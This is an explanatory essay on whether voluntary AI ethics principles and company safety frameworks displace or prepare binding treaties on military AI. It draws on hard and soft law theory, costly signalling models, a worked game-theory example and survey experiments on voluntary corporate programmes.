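# Voluntary AI ethics principles as a substitute for binding agreements

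## Voluntary principles and binding agreements as alternatives

Voluntary AI principles are published rules of conduct that a state or company sets for itself, or endorses, without legal obligation. They include defence ministries' codes of ethics for military AI, political declarations that many governments endorse together, and AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular model capabilities trigger. The main alternative is a binding agreement, usually a treaty. States now openly disagree about which approach to take to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Leading military powers offer principles, most other states want a treaty, and each side says the other's choice delays protection.

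Lawyers and political scientists debated non-binding agreements long before anyone proposed rules for AI. Their work provides the definitions and a fairly specific prediction about when principles and treaties interfere with each other.

### Hard law and soft law

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules on three scales, whereas many legal scholars classify a text only as binding or non-binding. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes over it.

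Two members of that team, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, used the scales to define hard and soft law. The law professor Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack later adopted their definition in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). Under it, hard law is binding, precise and subject to interpretation by a third party. Soft law is weaker on at least one of the three, so a vague treaty can be soft law too. Shaffer and Pollack grant that a single line between binding and non-binding texts makes sense to a judge, who has to decide whether a text binds. They think the scales better describe the choice facing a negotiator, who has more options.

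Suppose a defence ministry publishes this sentence: "Our armed forces will use AI responsibly and keep appropriate human judgement over their weapons." Its obligation is low, because the ministry made the rule alone and can withdraw it tomorrow. Nobody outside the ministry can say which conduct would break it, so precision is low as well, and no third party has any say. Now suppose a treaty with this rule: "No party shall attack a person with an AI-guided weapon unless a human operator has approved that target." A standing commission may inspect the approval records and give binding rulings on complaints. The treaty rule scores high on all three scales. Abbott and colleagues scored real agreements in the same way, and many of them fall between the two inventions:

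| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented treaty rule, with commission | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |
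| Invented principle | Low | Low | Low |

The superpowers' arms control treaties delegated very little authority to third parties. A realistic treaty on military AI would probably look the same, so the fair comparison is between voluntary principles and a binding, precise rule that the parties police themselves. Negotiators can also weaken the obligation within a treaty. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which lets a party leave if it alone decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

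For AI principles, precision may matter about as much as legal force. Courts play a small part in most areas of international relations, so, as Abbott and colleagues observe, vague norms are mostly interpreted by the governments they are supposed to govern. A ministry that promises "appropriate" judgement will also decide what is appropriate. But a more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. In Abbott and colleagues' example, people normally drive at 50 miles per hour on a road and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual, so the instruction "drive slowly" produces slower traffic than a speed limit of 55.

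The scales also do not measure content. A declaration that disclaims all legal force can have the same substance as a treaty. After a breach of a treaty, other states can make a legal claim and seek legal remedies, whereas under a non-binding text they can use only normative argument and political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this difference matters much in practice when no court has strong authority. But they pointed out that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states believe it does.

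### Why governments choose the softer form

Guzman (2005), in *The Design of International Agreements*, called it puzzling that states, which have few means of enforcement under international law, so often weaken their promises further by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement or by choosing soft law. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise his answer, a government that is unsure whether it will want to comply chooses the form whose breach would least damage its reputation.

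Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gave a fuller account of the motives for informal agreements. He called the phrase "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" because no court can compel a state to perform its side of a treaty. A treaty does make breach more politically damaging, because senior officials have made a specific written promise in public and put the country's reputation at risk. An informal agreement risks less of that reputation. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, similarly describes formal arms control agreements as legally binding and informal ones as politically binding.

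A government may want the smaller stake that comes with an informal agreement for several reasons, some of them respectable. Treaties are slow. Lipson cites a tally in which the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years to complete, the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than three, and SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, more than two. SALT II took seven years, and the US Senate never ratified it. An informal agreement doesn't need ratification, which shifts power from the legislature to the executive. It can also be kept secret, at least in part. Washington and Moscow ended the Cuban missile crisis with an exchange of letters and some secret oral promises. Informal agreements are also easy to revise. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC kept its production quotas informal, although they were central to its members' economies, because market conditions changed too fast for a treaty.

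SALT II is the most interesting of Lipson's cases on whether restraint can work without a ratified treaty. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in March 1981 his State Department announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The US stayed within the aggregate limits until December 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired. Although each side accused the other of violations, this was more than five years of restraint on strategic weapons without a treaty in force. However, the informal promise was precise because the limits the two governments observed came from seven years of treaty negotiation, and a newly written set of principles has no such text to rely on.

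The superpowers nearly always wanted treaties for arms control. Lipson explains that weapons took years to build and surveillance could detect them, so each government could estimate what it would give up by accepting a limit over the life of an agreement. Military AI is harder to predict and monitor, because a developer can change how a drone behaves with a software update, and satellite photographs can't show whether the drone waits for a human's approval. If Lipson's reasoning applies to military AI, even governments that sincerely want restraint are likely to choose informal agreements.

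But according to the work that Shaffer and Pollack review, states tend to choose hard law when the benefits of cooperation are large and cheating would be both tempting and harmful to other states. Those conditions also describe military AI. However, governments bargain long and fiercely over binding agreements and then find them difficult to amend. Because there are strong reasons for either choice, a government's preference for principles is, on its own, weak evidence of its motives.

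### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

Most writers before 2010 described two relations between hard and soft law. The two can be alternatives, and a government picks the one that suits the problem. They can also be complements, where soft law fills in the details of a treaty or comes first and hardens later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, turned much of it into binding obligations. The same process took two years for the ozone layer, from the binding but vague Vienna Convention to the detailed Montreal Protocol.

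Shaffer and Pollack added a third relation, antagonism, in which states that dislike an existing agreement may promote new provisions elsewhere to weaken it. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods, in which the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) competed with norms from related bodies.

Shaffer and Pollack's *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* describes how a non-binding text can weaken a binding one. A WTO panel has some leeway when it interprets a trade agreement. Its members know when other institutions have issued environmental or food-safety norms that conflict with it, and they may want to avoid a clash or a political backlash. They can read the trade rule a little more narrowly without ever citing the other norm, which makes the binding rule less predictable. Binding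 law also affects non-binding texts. Once governments realise that such a text might influence a ruling, they bargain over it as hard as over a treaty, and the forum loses the informality that made it useful. The influence on panels is difficult to test, because a panel would seldom admit to it.

Binding agreements (hard law) and voluntary principles (soft law) can be expected to work against each other when powerful states disagree over a question on which some of them gain at the expense of others, and several institutions have a claim to handle it. Each state then takes the matter to the institution most likely to give the outcome it wants, a practice known as forum shopping. A state promotes hard law if it is certain of its interests and can gather enough support, and otherwise settles for soft law. Where powerful states agree, hard and soft law usually complement each other.

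Military AI seems to meet both conditions. The major powers disagree about who would lose most from limits, and the subject is under discussion in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly and a series of summits outside the UN. But the four forms of antagonism that Shaffer and Pollack list all involve new soft or hard law aimed at existing soft or hard law. When governments began to publish principles on military AI, there was no treaty on autonomous weapons to undermine, only proposals for one. Using soft law to forestall a treaty is a plausible fifth form, but their evidence supports it only by analogy.

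Shaffer and Pollack come closest to discussing weapons in a later article, *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security* (2011). They asked whether a state may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and whether outside states may use force to protect a population under the "responsibility to protect" doctrine. In both cases, they concluded, states and non-state groups had used soft-law pronouncements to undermine long-standing hard law, making the basic rules less clear.

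In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared by a divided vote that the use of nuclear weapons "is contrary to the rules of international law" (Burroughs, 2016, *Looking Back*). The Assembly has no power to legislate, so this was soft law, and the nuclear powers continued to claim a legal right to use the weapons in some circumstances. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held in an advisory opinion that their use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. One judge argued in an individual opinion that states had accepted, through treaties and the actions of the Security Council, that using nuclear weapons was permissible in certain circumstances (International Court of Justice, 1996). Thirty-five years after the Assembly's vote, both sides still had norms to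 cite. Even court rulings do not necessarily end such a dispute. Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer, in a 2009 article cited by Shaffer and Pollack, class the decisions of international tribunals as soft law because they set no binding precedent, though they grant that these decisions influence states through reputation.

In the nuclear dispute, the majority in the General Assembly relied on soft law against a few powerful states. In the dispute over military AI, the powerful states offer a non-binding text and the majority wants a binding one. The nuclear case is good evidence that binding and non-binding norms can remain in conflict for a generation, but weaker evidence that a great power's principles can stop a treaty.

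The law professor Margaret deGuzman has questioned whether complements and antagonists are distinct. Customary law often develops when one state acts on an interpretation that conflicts with the accepted one and other states come to follow it, so some antagonism is part of ordinary legal change. Shaffer and Pollack concede that there is no clear line. They rely instead on Laurence Helfer's distinction between norms that adjust existing rules and norms that challenge the principles behind those rules, and maintain that the second kind is more common than the literature had assumed. James Gathii, another law professor, replied to them that powerful states also exploit the label "soft". After the 2001 Doha Declaration on patents and public health, which could have widened access to medicines, the United States issued a statement calling the declaration merely political. A government that sponsors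 non-binding principles can later dismiss them in the same way.

### Substitutes, stepping stones and the missing comparison

Shaffer and Pollack use "antagonism" mainly to describe what states are trying to do. Intentions are hard to establish, and principles written in good faith can still cause a treaty to fail, so two terms that describe effects are more useful. A substitute is a voluntary instrument that makes a binding one less likely, whether or not its author intended that. A stepping stone is a voluntary instrument that makes a binding one more likely or supplies its text.

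Both definitions depend on a comparison with a world without the principles, which nobody can observe. Let *p*₁ be the probability of a binding agreement by some date, given that the principles exist, and *p*₀ the probability if nobody had published them. The principles are a substitute if *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀. If a treaty would almost certainly have failed anyway, with *p*₀ at 3 per cent, even the most obstructive principles could have lowered its chance by only three percentage points. If *p*₀ was 40 per cent, they could have done serious damage. Much of the disagreement between supporters of principles and supporters of a treaty is about *p*₀. Sceptics can argue that it is very small in a forum that decides by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, because one determined opponent can block a treaty. But *p*₀ also has to include the chance of a treaty in other forums, where it might pass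 without that opponent's consent.

Voluntary principles and the fate of a treaty can also have a common cause. A government that opposes a treaty has reason to publish principles and, separately, to block the negotiations. If the treaty fails, the principles seem to be responsible, when the government's opposition explains both. Similarly, states that are already close to agreement often issue a declaration on the way, which can then seem to have led to the treaty.

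In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If voluntary principles displaced such a treaty, the loss was small. Claims that principles have delayed protection therefore also depend on a guess about how much the treaty would have changed.

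Whether voluntary principles displace binding agreements or lead to them can still be answered, but only from some kinds of evidence. The order of events alone is weak evidence. Displacement is better supported when a government that had backed a treaty drops its support and gives the principles as its reason, or when delegates cite them as grounds for refusing to open negotiations. Negotiators copying the wording of a principle into a treaty draft would suggest the opposite. If nobody proposes a treaty because the principles seem to have dealt with the matter, there will usually be no record of that effect.

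The same three questions apply to every case, from the 1969 American renunciation of biological weapons to the November 2026 Geneva conference on autonomous weapons.

1. Was a binding proposal on the table when the principles appeared?
2. What would breaking the principles cost?
3. What then happened to the binding proposal?

The first gives a rough idea of *p*₀. If no binding agreement has been proposed, it is hard to argue that principles displaced one, except in the untraceable form just mentioned. Principles could plausibly have harmed a proposal that had a text and many sponsors. The second checks whether the principles restrained anyone in the meantime, because sincere and insincere governments alike can make a promise they can break without penalty (cheap talk, in the language of game theory). The third takes time to assess. The human rights covenant came eighteen years after the declaration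 that prepared the way for it, so an assessment in the declaration's fifth year would have found no treaty.

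## When a promise of self-restraint is believable

A government that publishes principles on military AI knows whether it means to keep them, but its rivals have to guess. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many other products, make a state's intentions harder to judge. A state can cheaply adapt a civilian model for military use, so other states can't easily tell why it is developing one. A published promise gives them some evidence of its intentions. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on whether a government that didn't intend to keep the promise would have made it too.

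### What cheap talk can convey

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can lie or be vague. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

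Suppose the danger a state's new drones pose to its neighbour is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the state knows the number. The neighbour wants countermeasures that match the danger, so a danger of 0.6 calls for countermeasures of 0.6, but the state would prefer them to be 0.1 lower. If the neighbour believed any exact figure the state gave, the state would understate the danger by 0.1, and the neighbour would soon stop believing it.

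The state can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it reports "below", the neighbour prepares for the average of that range, 0.35, and if it reports "above", the neighbour prepares for 0.85. At a true danger of exactly 0.7 the state wants countermeasures of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. If the state instead wanted countermeasures 0.25 lower than the neighbour did, no dividing line would make its reports credible, and the neighbour would ignore them. Some of the vagueness in diplomatic texts may arise because a more exact assurance would not have been credible.

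Two rivals usually want to avoid the same accidents. Neither wants a software fault to start a war, so if they announce how their unmanned ships will behave when they meet, both gain by telling the truth. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis was useful for the same reason, although neither government trusted the other. Rivals' interests differ much more when they state their intentions. A government that plans to dominate its rival wants that rival to relax at least as much as a peaceful government does, so both kinds of government would willingly publish the same principles.

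Yoder and Spaniel's *Costly Concealment* disputes most writers' assumption that a hostile government loses nothing by keeping up friendly talk. In its formal model, states can reassure each other simply by maintaining a cooperative public narrative, because hiding hostility has drawbacks. If the paper is right, years of consistent restraint in a government's public language are some evidence of its intentions, though a single declaration would still be very little.

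### Four ways to make a promise costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their statements more credible. They can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by immediately paying for something expensive, such as a troop mobilisation. Political scientists call the punishment for a broken commitment an audience cost, and many count damage to the country's reputation abroad as part of it.

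*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs, to Fearon's two. The four differ in whether the sender incurs the cost immediately or later, and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI examples |
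|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | Public policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover the cost | More interpretable AI models, alternative design principles for AI systems |

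The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 is an example of tying hands. Reducible costs are less familiar. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters while threatening war. The shelters are expensive, but the government recovers part of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its citizens die. To make a promise of restraint believable, a state must instead recover its expense by keeping the peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, suggests that the country could house many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

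Spending a lot on a promise makes it credible only if the expense would burden an insincere state more than a sincere one. Some of CSET's examples look doubtful by this standard. An aggressive government also wants AI systems it can understand, so money spent on interpretability reveals little about its aims. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on making AI models follow their written specifications, which governments and developers want for their own reasons.

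If an aggressive state expects AI to give it dominance, it has more to gain than a restrained state from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime. In one formal model, it will therefore accept any unconditional cost, whether sunk or installment, that a restrained state would accept. A cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

Quek tested the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6. With a sunk cost, the average ratings were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, so only the high cost made the threat more credible. Tied hands gave the same pattern, with ratings of 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91. Installment costs had a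 weaker effect, and even a high cost did not make the threat significantly more credible than no cost. Reducible costs were the exception, with ratings that rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

If these results carry over to AI principles, a mildly embarrassing penalty makes a promise hardly more believable than no penalty at all. That is far from certain, since the participants were judging threats, and Quek told them exactly what each threat cost. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives reasons to think that promises of restraint are harder to make credible than threats. A government that really is willing to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, but sincere restraint often makes a government less safe, because giving up a weapon to reassure one rival also weakens it against every other country. Sincere governments may therefore make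 only modest gestures, which insincere ones can easily copy.

Yoder adds that a rival often can't tell why a state shows restraint. A state that renounces one use of AI may be restrained in general, or it may never have valued that use.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival believes there is a 0.4 probability that another state is restrained and a 0.6 probability that it is an opportunist. The state can sign a promise never to deploy a certain AI weapon. Being believed is worth *B* = 10 to either type, perhaps because the rival scales back its own programme. Deploying the weapon later is worth 20 to an opportunist and nothing to a restrained state. Any state that signs and then deploys incurs a penalty *P*, while a state that never signed can deploy without penalty.

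A restrained state signs, because it gains *B* and will never incur the penalty. An opportunist gets 20 if it deploys the weapon without signing, *B* if it signs and keeps its promise, and *B* + 20 − *P* if it signs and breaks its promise.

| *B* | *P* | Refuse | Sign and keep | Sign and break | The opportunist's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 25 | Sign and break |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 | Refuse |
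| 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 35 | Sign and break |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 25 | Sign and keep |

With a penalty of 5, both restrained and opportunist states sign, so the rival learns nothing from the signature and still puts the probability of restraint at 0.4. With a penalty of 15, an opportunist does better by not signing, so the rival can conclude that any state that signs is restrained.

An opportunist gets the weapon whether it refuses to sign or signs and cheats, so the weapon's value doesn't affect that choice. It signs and cheats only if the value of being believed, *B*, exceeds the penalty. When *B* rises to 30, a penalty of 15 no longer deters it from signing. If signing voluntary principles brings prestige, contracts or lighter regulation, more states and companies will sign, but each signature becomes weaker evidence of restraint unless the penalty rises too.

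In the bottom row, the penalty is larger than the gain from deploying the weapon, so even an opportunist signs and keeps its word. The rival learns nothing about the state's character from the signature, but it has less need to, because the penalty is enough to make the state keep its promise. Patell and Guest derive the same result in their own model. By contrast, in the row where *B* is 10 and *P* is 15, the signature is very informative, but the promise changes no state's behaviour, because the only signers are states that would never have deployed the weapon. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same complaint about many treaties.

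Actual groups of signatories are probably mixed. Suppose that all restrained states sign and so do half of the opportunists, perhaps those whose domestic press is too weak to expose a breach. The probability that a signatory is restrained then rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.57. A signature is therefore some evidence of restraint, but few defence ministries would cut their forces because of it. A refusal is much more informative than a signature in this example, since only opportunists refuse. In practice, a restrained state may also refuse if it fears a third country, so treating every refusal as a sign of opportunism is risky.

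The example also simplifies by holding *B* fixed. A rival that only partly believes a promise will offer less in return for it, so cheating becomes less attractive as more opportunists sign.

### When power or leaders change

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a much harder promise believable, namely that it would not threaten its rivals' survival if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage". A country with this advantage could get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but they worry that rivals might fear it enough to attack first.

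A promise made today would have to survive the "power shift" problem. A penalty that looks large now might look trivial to a state that AI had made far richer and stronger, and other countries can punish a broken promise only while the state still needs them. In the bottom row of the worked example, even an opportunist kept its word, but if AI raised the value of deploying the weapon from 20 to 200, breaking the promise would be worth 205 to the opportunist and keeping it only 30.

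Yoder describes the same difficulty in ordinary power politics. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak and to stop once it is strong. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing.

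There is also a "type shift" problem even if today's leaders are sincere, because officials leave office and those who stay may change their minds when dominance comes within reach. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *V* the rival's loss if that happens, and *c* the rival's loss from attacking first. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back only if *pV* is no larger than *c*. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, the rival will attack whenever it puts *p* above 10 per cent, even if it is certain that the current leaders are sincere.

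The worked example has the same weakness. When *B* was 10, a penalty of 15 was enough to stop opportunists from signing. But suppose a restrained government signs and an opportunist wins the next election. The country has already received the benefit of being believed. The new government would now gain 20 by breaking the promise and lose 15 to the penalty, so it breaks the promise. So a penalty can be large enough to show that today's leaders are sincere but too small to make their successors keep the promise.

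Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking, and might only need to last until they catch up. Most existing AI principles concern particular weapons and safeguards rather than national survival, so they are easier to make credible than the promise in this model.

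### Who would punish a broken promise?

Voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise of self-restraint. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), a survey experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, found that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it. But Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) that citizens were no less supportive of such a president than of a consistent one, though they did find the usual penalty for backing out of a military commitment.

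This fits Yoder's view that many publics are hawkish and would rather punish a leader for conceding than for being too tough. Even for threats, the historical evidence for audience costs is thin. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that these costs were crucial in any of them.

Foreign audiences seem somewhat more dependable. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. This information reduced the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was 5 points and not statistically significant, although a finer scale showed a small, significant drop. Even when respondents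 doubted a country's commitments, they still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of mutual concern.

So other countries do penalize a government for breaking a promise, but rivals do so more than allies. A government that has decided to break its word to a rival may already have accepted losing that rival's good opinion.

A penalty also works as a signal only if the rival knows about it. Historians have found that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to President Kennedy's domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. A more recent experiment gives the theory more support. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who either threatened a US military base and then backed down, or never made a threat. Participants thought the leader's own people would be 28.6 percentage points less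 likely to approve after an empty threat. They expected about the same penalty in a dictatorship as in a democracy. However, the experiment again tested threats rather than promises of self-restraint, and members of the public may judge foreign leaders differently from intelligence analysts.

AI creates misunderstandings of its own. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon added a promise of restraint to its directive on autonomous weapons, rivals might infer that it had new capabilities to restrain. They also cite research on how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A rival that doesn't distinguish companies from their government might doubt the government's promises because of what a company does. Security experts may also be less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of the same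 error by a person, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*. A rival might therefore treat a malfunction as a broken promise.

Secrecy is probably the most serious problem. A rival can trust a promise about military AI only if it believes that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Patell and Guest explain why both are hard to verify. Methods for inspecting AI systems are immature, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train some safeguards away after an inspection. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking computing power across a whole country. Even a state that means to keep its promise may refuse such checks, because inspectors could learn how to build better AI.

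Suppose *B* is still 10 and *P* still 15 in the worked example, but outsiders would detect only half of all breaches. The expected penalty falls to 7.5, so signing and then cheating is worth 22.5 to an opportunist, more than the 20 it gets by refusing to sign. Opportunists therefore sign again, and the rival's estimate returns to 0.4.

### Observable signs of sincerity

A rival can't observe intentions, but it can look for five features that, according to the theory, an opportunist would find hard to imitate. None is conclusive, and the first three matter most in combination, because a penalty won't deter anyone if nobody can recognise or detect a breach.

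1. Breaking the promise would be expensive. Some identifiable body, such as a legislature, a court, an ally or a large customer, would have to impose the penalty, and the penalty would have to be large compared with the benefits of being believed. General talk of reputation is weaker evidence, particularly if the likely critics are people whose opinion the government already disregards.

2. The promise is precise. Critics will struggle to prove a breach of a vague promise, so the penalty is close to zero however angry they are. The promise should also forbid something that the state would otherwise have wanted.

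3. Outsiders can inspect. Inspection makes detection more likely and so raises the expected penalty. It is worth more when the inspectors choose what to examine and can publish without permission. Some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, on varying terms.

4. The state keeps its promise when doing so hurts. Good behaviour means little while a state is weak, or has no use for the weapon it gave up. It means much more during a war, or after the state has become strong enough to ignore complaints. Unfortunately this evidence tends to arrive late, when a rival may already have had to decide whether to trust the promise.

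5. The current leaders bind their successors. A minister who can replace a code of ethics with a new one has not done so. Legislation is harder to reverse, and assets held abroad or automatic penalties may be harder still. Patell and Guest propose a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. For automatic penalties they point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

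## Experiments on whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for law

Voluntary principles can displace a binding rule without convincing any rival, because the voters, campaigners or officials who wanted the rule may decide they no longer need it. This effect seldom leaves a historical record, but researchers can test for it experimentally by comparing people's support for a law with and without news of a voluntary programme. The main experiments concern American companies, mostly on environmental questions.

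### Milder rules in place of strict ones

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict regulation by adopting much milder rules of their own. They surveyed activists, government officials and voters, three groups that demand environmental laws. The article's supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), describes the samples. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The two samples of officials, 923 people in 2015 and 608 in 2016, included mayors, council members and legislative staff.

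The researchers asked participants about six possible laws. Five were bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may harm bees), plastic food packaging, and wind turbines where they might endanger birds. The sixth would have required all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Participants read a short argument for each side of a law and gave their opinion. They then read about a supposed voluntary programme and gave their opinion again.

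A programme was "broad" if every company in the industry joined and "narrow" if only half did. It was also either "deep" or "shallow". In the deep version of the packaging programme, companies used at least 70 per cent recycled plastic, and in the shallow version 30 per cent. In the shallow car programme, companies promised 40 miles per gallon, barely more than the fleet average that existing rules required for 2020. Finally, participants considered the same programme with its breadth switched, from all companies to half or the reverse.

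The table gives the change in support for the law, on a scale from 0 to 100. Activists and the 2015 officials each considered three laws, and the ranges cover the average results for the first, second and third law they saw.

| Group | Broad and deep | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep | Narrow and shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
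| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Broad programmes also reduced the general public's support for legislation more than narrow ones did. Unlike the activists, however, the public did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes. An industry concerned only with public opinion could therefore have made weak commitments, as long as every company joined.

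Malhotra and colleagues tested more levels of participation with the 2016 officials, on four of the six laws. Averaged over those laws, support fell by about 3 points when half of the companies joined, 1 point at 55 per cent, 5 points at 75 per cent, 8 points at 95 per cent and 13 points when all of them joined. The last 5 per cent of companies accounted for about 40 per cent of the effect of full participation. On fuel efficiency, the drop in support grew more, from 6 points to 15, when the last 5 per cent joined.

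Some of the gap between broad and narrow programmes comes from the order of the questions. A narrow, deep programme lowered Audubon affiliates' support for the law by 6 points when they considered it before a broad one. It had no such effect when they had just read about a programme that every company joined, perhaps because covering half an industry then seemed inadequate. In the officials' first answers on the first law they saw, which avoid this problem, broad programmes reduced support by 9 points and narrow ones by 4, so breadth still mattered, but less than the table suggests.

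The samples of officials were also narrow. About 9 per cent of those invited completed the survey in 2015, and about 6 per cent in 2016. At least three-quarters of the respondents worked in local government, and only around 100 of the 2015 sample were federal officials.

Simulations in Malhotra (2019) suggest that voluntary programmes affect political outcomes more than the shifts in opinion might imply. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of simulated cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when companies adopted broad but shallow programmes, and 4 per cent when the programmes were broad and deep. A modest shift in opinion can decide a contest if the two sides start out close. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

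### When a company's promise raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered two ways people might respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. People might think the private sector was handling the problem and lose interest in a law, or the company's action might alert them to a problem that needed a law. In two studies, an announced change could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on political orientation. A later research summary, apparently referring to this article, describes the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives.

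In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) tried to explain why earlier results conflicted. They ran two experiments on ESG (environmental, social and governance) commitments, the usual label for corporate pledges of this kind. The experiments had more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, and used real company pledges instead of imaginary ones. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges improved the company's image but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make Coca-Cola more persuasive when it took a public position on the law.

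The other experiment concerned neonicotinoids, the subject that had drawn the strongest public reaction in the earlier work. Participants read about efforts by Walmart, the largest American retailer, to limit the insecticides. Support for regulating them rose by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing effects behind this small change. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were less likely to expect the company to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law. They were also more likely to believe that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

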